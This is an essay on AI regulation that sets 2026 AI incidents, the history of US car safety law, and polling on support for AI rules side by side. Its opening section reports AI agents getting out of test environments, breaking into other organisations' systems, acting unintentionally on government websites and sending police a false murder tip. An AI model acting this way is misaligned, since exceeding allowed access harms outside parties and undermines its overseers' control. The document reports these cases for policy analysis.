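### The AI incidents of 2026

Several events in 2026 might have served as focusing events for AI. Reuters noted in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and breaking into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, Fortune reported that month, a model sent a false tip about unsolved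 murders to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam.

Criminals' use of AI did more damage. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI.

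The near miss involved PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers found a pair of critical flaws in it, called PHP2Shell, with the help of AI, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

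| Event | Visible victims? | A cause people can name? | A remedy ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching outside systems | Few | Yes, the companies identified their own models | Partly, in proposals for testing and reporting |
| Rise in cyberattacks | Many, but scattered | Only in part, since criminals and weak security also contributed | Mostly ordinary security practice |
| PHP2Shell | Hardly any | Flaws in PHP, which AI helped to find | A software fix |

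The escaped agents make the strongest case for a law on frontier models, because nobody can blame a criminal for them. A clear culprit can sometimes lead to a law even when few or no people were hurt. China made it a crime to edit the genes of human embryos for pregnancy after one scientist announced the birth of edited babies in 2018. The cyberattacks hurt many more people but make a weaker case for a new AI law, because the British agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. PHP2Shell is the weakest case, because AI also helped researchers find the flaws and get them fixed.

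The remaining condition is an official willing to act. On September 14, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November, Reuters was quoting him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. The dates only partly support crediting the incidents for this change. Trump announced an AI task force on October 4, according to the Washington Examiner, before Anthropic's report and PHP2Shell. The rise in cyberattacks had begun by then, but so had the midterm election campaign. On September 16, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had already described lawmakers as more willing to regulate, while warning that it might not happen quickly.

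Trump had not become an advocate for a law either. On November 19, Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The incidents probably helped make AI risk a respectable subject in Washington, which matters for the politics stream. But no one in the White House was doing for an AI bill what Campbell had done for the drug bill, and the lack of visible victims made it harder for supporters in Congress to argue for one.

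### Can a society afford to wait for a disaster?

For many technologies, waiting to regulate has caused serious harm, but societies have been able to recover from it. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 105 people in the United States in 1937, and the drug safety law passed the next year later kept thalidomide off the American market. The disaster gave officials evidence of what could go wrong and legislators a reason to act. A government that regulates without either may choose the wrong rule, as Parliament did when it wrote the Locomotive Acts too broadly.

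This defence assumes that smaller disasters come first and that governments respond to them in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology causes a serious but survivable accident about once every five years and carries a 1% yearly chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The government acts only after an accident, and then needs five years to put in place rules that remove the danger.

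- The chance that the catastrophe comes before the first warning is 0.01 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or 4.8%.
- If a warning does come first, the chance of catastrophe during the next five years is about 4.9%.
- The total risk is about 9.4%.

In this example, the slow response adds as much risk as the wait for a warning. If the government had drafted a law in advance and could respond in one year, the total would fall to 5.7%. If the response still took five years and only one accident in four led to a law, the total would rise to about 21%.

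Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and if the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the expected harm from waiting would be close to zero. People who think the worst outcomes are far-fetched can therefore accept this arithmetic and still prefer to wait, but only if they are confident that the probability is low. A record without catastrophes can't give them much confidence, because every society that survives to look back has such a record, however high the risk was.

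Governments can learn from a near miss without suffering the disaster itself. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* gives nuclear weapons as an example. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and effective treaties came only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. It is encouraging that the treaties did not require a nuclear war, but alarming that experts had already understood the danger for 17 years and that the crisis could easily have ended in war.

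Governments can learn more from near misses. Wiener suggests standing bodies to investigate crises, so that someone is responsible for finding the cause before attention fades. For AI, such a body could investigate an escaped agent the way aviation investigators examine a near collision between two aircraft. It could ask what would have happened if the agent had been more capable or had a target where it could do more harm. The body would need the companies' records, so legislators would have to pass at least a reporting law before the disaster.

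## Accepting a risky technology and demanding rules for it

Cars killed about 47,000 Americans in 1965, but mostly one or two at a time, so no single disaster forced Congress to act. The federal government had set hardly any standards for how companies built cars, and Americans bought more than nine million new ones that year. Those sales don't show that the public had accepted the danger, because someone can prefer having a car to going without one and still want the government to make cars safer.

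### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

A person's attitude to a risky technology has at least four parts, and each is a poor guide to the others:

1. Whether they use it or put up with it despite its risks, which is acceptance in the narrow sense.
2. Whether they judge the level of risk acceptable, meaning that more safety would not be worth what it cost.
3. Whether they say the government should regulate it, which is demand for rules.
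4. Whether they do anything political about it, such as changing their vote. This depends on the issue's salience, or how much it weighs in what voters and politicians actually do.

A commuter with no bus service may drive every day and still think that cars kill too many people. Someone else may think mountain climbing is far too dangerous without wanting a law against it. Most airline passengers seem content with the risk of flying, partly because officials inspect aircraft, and few would want the inspections to stop. People's satisfaction with a risk is therefore weak evidence against regulating it.

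People can also support a rule without it affecting how they vote. In 2013, polls found that around nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers. A Senate proposal to extend the checks failed with 54 of the 60 votes it needed, probably in part because opponents cared more about the issue than most supporters did.

### What Starr inferred from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from people's past behavior how safe a technology needs to be. He assumed that society uses trial, error and correction to reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident statistics should show what the public will tolerate. Economists call this approach revealed preferences.

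Starr compared the risk of death in various activities with their estimated monetary benefits. He concluded that people would accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary risks with the same benefit. He also found that the acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new lines to Starr's data and got very different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit instead of the third power. The line for involuntary risks rested on only four points: cars, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no obvious benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. The new lines for voluntary and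 involuntary risks crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them, of 1,000 or any other number.

The estimates of benefit were unreliable too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method, based on the industry's output, gave about $100. Under Starr's cubic rule, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10), which is as large as the gap he claimed to have found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

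Starr's number does not hold up against Otway and Cohen's criticism. They did not deny that people tolerate more danger when they choose it and feel in control, and that general idea still holds. Starr had also attached caveats to his figures, but people who cited the figures often left the caveats out.

### What people said when asked

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about which risks they found acceptable. They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to nuclear power. Some participants rated the benefits to society and others rated the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial got a 20. Everyone then judged whether the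 current risk of each item was acceptable, could be higher or was too high, and in the last two cases by how many times.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The percentages are shares of all the judgements participants made:

| Judgement of the current risk | 1978 study | 2013 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
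| Acceptable as it is | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |

The 1978 results contradicted Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance, but partly supported his conclusion about benefits. Once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants called acceptable, the risks tended to be higher for more beneficial activities, although the correlations were modest (0.31 in one group and 0.42 in the other). This relationship was absent in 2013.

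Fox-Glassman and Weber think "should be safer" judgements most likely dropped because regulation and better technology had reduced many of the 30 risks. The Oregon group may also have been stricter to begin with, since its members were unusually liberal and environmentally minded. The two samples were too small and too different to establish the reason for the drop. If the first explanation is right, people became satisfied with these risks partly because governments had regulated them.

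The average answers in 2013 implied that cars would have to be about 5 to 8 times less risky to be acceptable. Handguns ranked as the riskiest item, yet the average answer for them was close to "no change". These averages should be read with some caution because participants could write in any number. The same method implied that skiing should be 7 to 12 times safer, which seems high for a recreational sport. An average close to "no change" could also hide a split between people who want much less risk and people who would allow more.

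Another problem is that the surveys' question combined dissatisfaction with a risk and demand for rules. The instructions told participants that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so someone who thought skiing was too dangerous but opposed any law about it had no good way to say so.

### Why the two methods disagree

Starr's method treats a risk as acceptable if people keep taking it. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) explains that this is wrong because people choose between courses of action, and the risk comes with whichever one they pick. A driver who sets off for work has accepted the whole trip because the alternatives are worse, but would still prefer the same trip with less danger.

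Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is worth $5,000 a year to a commuter beyond what she pays for it, but she would pay $1,000 a year to eliminate the risk of a crash. She buys the car because she is still $4,000 a year better off with it. A design that halved the risk for an extra $200 a year would make her another $300 a year better off. If no company sells such a car, or she can't tell which cars are safer, no one can tell from her purchase that she wants one.

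American drivers' choices were limited in this way. Half of American families owned a car by 1927 and 83% by 1970, according to Haight and Thieme's *Regulating Automobiles* (2013), and living without one became harder as towns spread out to suit drivers. Starr had noticed that people drove more as driving became safer, and he took the level at which the risk settled to be what society judged acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that real disposable income had risen about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold. More people may have driven because they could afford to.

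Some of the people at risk from a technology did not choose to be. Fischhoff compares a worker who lives beside a factory for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move away when it opened. A limit on emissions treats them alike, although only the worker gets something in return. He proposes that a technology should count as acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Few technologies could strictly pass this test, and cars would probably fail it because they kill pedestrians. But the test covers people whom a study of drivers' behaviour leaves out. Fischhoff also notes that British safety officials preferred the word "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off comes along, a description that fits the car of 1965 rather well.

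Surveys have the opposite weakness, because someone who tells a researcher that cars should be eight times safer may still refuse to pay for the improvement or drive more slowly. Asking whether people want a particular device at a particular price would be more informative, but neither method did that.

### Why people want rules for some risks more than others

Fischhoff's team also asked participants to rate each risk on nine characteristics, such as how new it was and how much control people had over it. The ratings fell into two groups. The first, which the researchers called dread, covered risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening on a gut level. The second covered risks that seemed new, delayed or poorly understood.

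Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) made these findings famous and linked them to the desire for regulation. Dread mattered most. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict rules to reduce it. When a technology is unfamiliar, people may see even an accident that kills nobody as a warning of worse to come, which helps explain the reaction to Three Mile Island. Experts paid more attention than the public did to the number of deaths expected each year.

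This predicts weak demand for car safety rules. On Fox-Glassman and Weber's seven-point scales, driving scored 2.6 for dread and nuclear power 5.3, while driving scored twice as high as nuclear power for control. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi complained in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society did too little to reduce familiar, voluntary risks such as driving and gave too much weight to improbable but vivid ones.

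The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that such research neglects the social processes that decide which dangers a society worries about. Slovic and colleagues replied that it could still inform policy even if it couldn't answer every question. Their reply is fair, but the history of the car supports Douglas and Wildavsky. Although driving was no newer or less familiar in 1966 than in 1956, people had changed their minds about who was responsible for the deaths.

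### How drivers came to take the blame

Americans did once demand a safety standard for cars. In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require a device that would stop any car in the city from going faster than 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that this threat prompted the industry to organise, and to direct public anger at reckless drivers and careless pedestrians instead of at cars.

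For the next four decades, safety campaigns concentrated on better roads, driver education and enforcement. Police reports supported this approach because officers mainly recorded which driver had broken the law and seldom recorded which part of the car had injured someone. According to Mashaw and Harfst in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the prevailing beliefs before 1966 were that safety did not sell and that crashes were unavoidable because drivers would always misbehave.

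Drivers cause most crashes, but what injures people in a crash is a separate problem that can be addressed without better drivers. Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, studied people who had lived through falls from great heights. He found that survival depended largely on how the body came to a stop, and later led research on vehicle crashes at Cornell University.

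Engineers could make the same crash survivable without changing anything about the driver, by increasing the distance over which the driver's body came to a stop. A body's average deceleration is its speed squared, divided by twice its stopping distance. A person moving at 30 miles per hour who hits a hard dashboard and stops within 5 centimetres undergoes about 180 times the force of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car body stretch that distance to 50 centimetres, the figure falls to about 18. In 1954 John Stapp, an Air Force doctor strapped into a rocket sled, briefly underwent more than 40 times the force of gravity and survived.

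### Nader, the Senate and the 1966 law

By 1965 this research had reached politicians. Some states already required seat belts, Congress had ordered safety standards for cars the federal government bought, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff was holding hearings. That July, Senator Robert Kennedy pressed executives of General Motors (GM) on what the company spent on outside safety research. They answered that it had spent about $1.25 million, in a year when it had earned $1.7 billion.

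Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had advised Ribicoff's staff, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November. He argued that manufacturers knew how to protect people in crashes but chose to spend the money on styling. In the best-known chapter, he accused GM of selling a car that easily went out of control, the Chevrolet Corvair. A government study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but the book's larger argument about injuries did not depend on his claim about the Corvair.

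GM hired detectives to investigate Nader. They followed him and asked his acquaintances about his sex life and politics, as *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* recounts. In March 1966 GM's president apologised to him at a televised Senate hearing. The scandal gave the public someone to blame, which tens of thousands of separate crashes had not done. The death rate had also been rising since 1961, so Congress might have acted without the scandal. President Lyndon Johnson had already proposed a bill, but it let officials decide whether to set standards. Congress made standards compulsory, and neither the Senate nor the House recorded a vote against.

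Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. Its main requirements were:

- The government had to issue its first safety standards for new vehicles by the end of January 1967. Each had to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that a test could show whether a car complied.
- Companies could not sell new cars that failed the standards, and faced fines if they did.
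- Manufacturers had to notify owners of safety defects, although they did not have to pay for repairs until Congress amended the law in 1974.
- States could not set different standards for the same aspect of a car's performance, an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides a lower one.

The first 20 standards took effect for cars built from 1968. They included requirements for seat belts, stronger door latches, padded interiors and steering columns that collapsed instead of spearing the driver. Few of these devices were new, and the law mostly made companies fit them as standard.

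### How much did the law reduce deaths?

*Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992) gives death rates on American roads for the decades before and after the law. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 8.8 in 1947 to 5.2 in 1961, then rose to 5.5 by 1965. The rate began to fall steadily in 1971 and reached 2.7 in 1983.

The rate halved after 1965, falling by about 3.9% a year, but it had already fallen by about 3.7% a year between 1947 and 1961 with no such law. As with the steamboats, a simple comparison of before and after gives the law too much credit. Roads and medical care were also improving, and in 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

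Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required safety devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman, who had also criticised the drug law of 1962, replied that drivers who feel better protected have less reason to be careful. If the devices make each crash 20% less likely to kill the driver, but drivers respond by having 25% more crashes, driver deaths stay the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrian deaths rise by 25%, because the devices don't protect pedestrians.

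Peltzman used the pattern of deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many there would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the law. Actual deaths were about as high as he predicted. He concluded that drivers' behaviour had offset nearly all of the law's benefit, and his figures over time suggested that the law had saved some drivers and passengers but led to more pedestrian deaths.

Peltzman's conclusion depended on a forecast in a decade when much else was changing, including a surge of young drivers from the baby boom. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman had included trucks and motorcycles, which the car standards did not cover. Robertson instead compared cars built before and after the standards on the same roads, and in 1981 estimated that federal rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. This is a better test because drivers of old and new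 cars have the same speed limits and hospitals, although they may drive differently.

Robert Crandall and colleagues, in *Regulating the Automobile* (1986), also found that most of the improvement came in cars from the 1966 to 1974 model years, when the main standards arrived. They estimated that deaths would have been about 40% higher without the safety features, and rejected Peltzman's theory that riskier driving completely offset the benefits. Later research on seat belts mostly supports their conclusion. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that when American states required people to wear seat belts, deaths inside cars fell and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not noticeably rise.

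Some drivers probably take more risks when they feel safer, but the evidence that this cancels the benefit is weak. Even if Crandall's estimate is right, the law may deserve less than half the credit for the fall in the death rate. His estimate implies that without the safety features, the 1983 rate would have been 1.4 times the actual 2.7, or about 3.8. The features would then account for 1.1 of the 2.8 fall since 1965, or about two-fifths. Mashaw and Harfst similarly report that the safety agency, in its own research, attributes much of the long decline to other causes. Even two-fifths may overstate the law's effect, since companies might have fitted some of the devices anyway.

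Seat belts would have saved more people if more drivers had used them. For 1974 models, the agency required most cars to have a system that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers were furious, and by the end of 1974 Congress had barred the agency from requiring the system. In the early 1980s fewer than one driver in six wore a belt. Public support for regulating carmakers did not mean people wanted rules on their own behavior.

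## Public support for AI rules and why it has been slow to become law

Most American adults have now used AI, and most want the government to regulate it more. These are compatible, just as people could buy a car in 1965 and still want it to be safer. It is harder to explain why Congress had passed no AI law comparable to the car safety law by December 2026, even though repeated polls had found majority support for stricter rules.

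### People who use AI also want rules for it

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults conducted between July 5 and August 1, 2026. It found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Even so, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, almost the same share as among all adults (50%). Some use was not by choice, since 31% of employed adults said their job required it.

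*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports lower use than the Rutgers survey. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 49% said they used AI chatbots. Pew asked only about chatbots, and did so five months earlier than Rutgers. It also recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas Rutgers surveyed people from online panels, who may use AI more than average. Pew's estimate of chatbot use is safer, but both surveys found plenty of unease. In Pew's, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same share, 64%, in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September.

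Demand for rules barely depends on how often people use AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 adults in October 2026, found that 76% said the government did too little to regulate AI. This included 73% of daily users, 76% of people who never used AI, and 84% of those who used it less than once a month, the highest share of any usage group.

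Support for strict AI regulation doesn't depend much on party either. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Rutgers found, those figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

### An experiment in seven countries

Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs rules doesn't have to give anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, using a method called a conjoint experiment. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals had three features:

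- **Objective:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation in AI.
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A computer set each proposal's features at random, so the safety proposals were on average like the innovation proposals in everything except their objective. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the objective must be the reason.

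People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point figure somewhat understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, and those pairs can't reveal which objective people prefer. If S is the share who chose safety when the two proposals differed on it:

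- (0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × S) = 56%
- S ≈ 61%

When people had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly six in ten choices favoured safety. That is a clear preference, but well below the 80% or more in some polls. Careless answers explain only part of the gap. People who click at random pull the result towards 50%, and about 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, but the preference was only slightly stronger among those who passed.

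The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072). Both results become significant without the survey weights, which correct for groups underrepresented in the sample. In India the weights were so large that one person could count as much as 17 average respondents, which makes the weighted estimate very uncertain.

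Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about economic growth. Inattention might also explain the Indian responses, since 53% of respondents there failed the reading test, the highest share of any country. It doesn't explain the Chinese responses, since only 31% failed there. Chinese respondents also expressed the strongest general support for regulating AI, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, so people can evidently want regulation without wanting safety to come first.

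The experiment also compared "elites" (highly educated, high-earning people in professional or managerial jobs) with everyone else. Elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, though they were keener on government control than on company control. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much their voters care about safety. But the comparison was not part of the study's original plan, and it covered well-off survey respondents, not politicians.

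### How firm is the support?

The size of the majority varies a good deal with the question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people to weigh rules against speed. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports results from a similar Quinnipiac University question. *Poll* (MediaPost, 2026) covers a Harris survey about a new agency. Navigator Research asked about more or less regulation in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

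| Survey | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slows | 80% |
| USC, October 2026 | The view that government does too little to regulate AI | 76% |
| Harris, published October 2026 (MediaPost) | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% of voters |
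| Navigator Research, October 2026 | More regulation | 66% |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks, over minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% |

The lowest figure comes from the question that gave people a good reason to choose the other side. Gallup's wording may have raised support for the rules a little, because it referred to "maintaining" them, as if they already existed. The United States had no general AI safety law to maintain, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

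Some people will agree with almost any survey statement, or give an opinion on a law that does not exist. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered an opinion. In the Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, probably because the question was too easy to agree with. People's answers also depend on what rules they think are already in force. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) studied a German telephone survey from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate. Demand for "more" regulation could therefore fall after a law passes, even if people remain just as worried about AI.

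The Gallup and Quinnipiac questions both named slower development as a drawback, but nearly two-thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. For many of them, slower development would be a benefit, so these results are less firm than they first appear.

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, then saw some of the drawbacks, such as higher costs for taxpayers or legal risks for companies. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, support for international cooperation dropped from 47% to 34% when it meant the United States giving up some control. Fathom reports that support for child safety, company accountability and verifiable standards held up when people saw the drawbacks. Fathom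 has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible because most of those drawbacks would affect someone other than the respondent.

None of the questions in the table included a price for the rules, such as $5 more a month for a chatbot that an independent laboratory had tested. The evidence indicates that a majority of Americans want more safety regulation of AI, but until a survey includes a price, nobody knows how much they would give up for it.

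### Popular, but seldom decisive

Many more Americans support regulating AI than consider it a priority. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research, but only 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By comparison, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% chose jobs and the economy, and 41% chose health care.

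In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults that month, a higher share, 35%, called AI one of the most important issues in their vote, EconoTimes reports. But respondents could name as many issues as they liked, and 85% named the economy.

In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres. The staff were probably about right, since just 7% of Navigator's respondents had put AI in their top five issues the previous December.

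That figure rose to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tested. By then AI ranked level with crime and taxes. Legislators who planned their year around the December figure would have been relying on badly outdated polling by the election. However, a rise over a few months may not last.

Voters who care about AI also struggle to express that concern by voting. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has no reason to switch parties over it, however strong their views.

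### Who should do the regulating?

People who agree that AI needs rules disagree about who should write them. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Confidence in the government also depends on which party holds the presidency. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats who lacked confidence rose from 54% to 74% between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, while the share of Republicans who lacked it fell from 70% to 61%. A bill that gives new powers to a federal agency will therefore tend to alarm supporters of the party that is out of office.

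Distrust doesn't seem to turn people against regulation itself. The USC researchers call distrust of big technology companies a key predictor of wanting more regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between support for regulating AI and trust in either technology firms or government across the seven countries they studied. Distrust probably matters more once there is a particular bill, when opponents can attack the responsible agency instead of arguing against safety.

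The most popular alternative is to rely on independent experts. When Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to.

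However, experts can't compel a company to hand over a model unless a legislature gives them that power. The legislature would also have to decide who appoints and pays them. Under the steamboat law of 1838, the owners paid the inspectors, and the inspections were often worthless. Support for "independent experts" may be so high partly because the phrase leaves these questions out.

### Olson and Wilson on why popular rules fail

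On gun control, a minority of voters care enough about the issue to frighten a senator. AI regulation has no obvious equivalent. Only 12% of Navigator's respondents wanted less of it, and there is little sign that many of them vote on the subject. The opponents with the most at stake are companies, and the standard explanation of their advantage comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His argument runs roughly like this:

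1. If a safety law passes, everyone gets the protection, including people who did nothing to help.
2. One person's letter or donation takes some effort and hardly changes the chance of success.
3. So each person does best by leaving the work to others, even when all of them want the law.
4. In a small group, each member has so much at stake that acting can be worthwhile even if it has to pay the whole cost alone.

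Suppose an AI rule would cost five companies $1 billion in total and bring 250 million adults benefits worth $2 billion. Although the rule would be well worth having, each company would lose $200 million, while each adult would gain only $8. If a company could cut the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points with $10 million of lobbying, it would save $20 million on average, twice what it spent. An adult with a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result would have little financial reason to give up an afternoon to support the rule.

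Olson thought that the large groups that do organise usually manage it by offering members something outsiders can't get, as a motoring club does with roadside assistance. But his theory doesn't easily explain laws like the car safety Act of 1966, because drivers were a huge, unorganised group and the manufacturers were few and rich.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson dealt with this problem in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted policies by whether people expect the costs and the benefits to fall on a few or on nearly everyone:

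| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised industry, as over car safety |
| **Costs fall on nearly everyone** | Client politics: an industry quietly wins favours, such as protection from competitors | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides, as with public pensions |

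Safety rules for frontier models are mostly like car safety rules in that they fall on a few companies. The proposed federal reporting rule, for instance, would have applied to about five. Wilson thought laws of this kind could pass only when a skilled "entrepreneur", such as Ralph Nader, took up the public's cause, usually with the help of a scandal or a crisis. In this account, the entrepreneur and the press do the organising, but the entrepreneur still needs public support to draw on.

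The theory also helps explain why some AI issues move faster than others. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. Only two House members voted against it. Identifiable victims could testify for the act, and few companies wanted to defend the images. Data centres are another example, with 72% in the Quinnipiac poll opposed to building one in their community. A planned data centre has few neighbours, and they know they will be affected and can all attend the same meeting. People at risk from a future model are too numerous to meet this way and do not know which of them will be harmed.

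Wilson's categories depend on what people believe about costs, and those beliefs can change. If voters come to think that a safety rule would slow the whole economy or let China take the lead in AI, they will see it as a cost to themselves. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people may be receptive to the argument about China.

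Some broader evidence suggests that public opinion alone does little to change policy. In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. After accounting for the views of affluent people and organised interests, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect. Critics reply that affluent and average Americans usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate and ordinary people get their way more often than the finding suggests. The elites in Lundgren and Tallberg's study also favoured safety, though less strongly than other people did, so this gap is probably a smaller obstacle than the one Olson described.

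### Should legislators discount these polls?

A legislator could reasonably argue that such opinions are too shallow to act on. Rutgers asked people whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans interviewed repeatedly between 1956 and 1960 and found that on some issues many people's answers changed almost as if at random. Legislators also can't learn from a poll which models to cover or what to test for. And voters who want regulation in general may hate the rule they get, as drivers did in 1974 when their cars would not start until they had buckled up.

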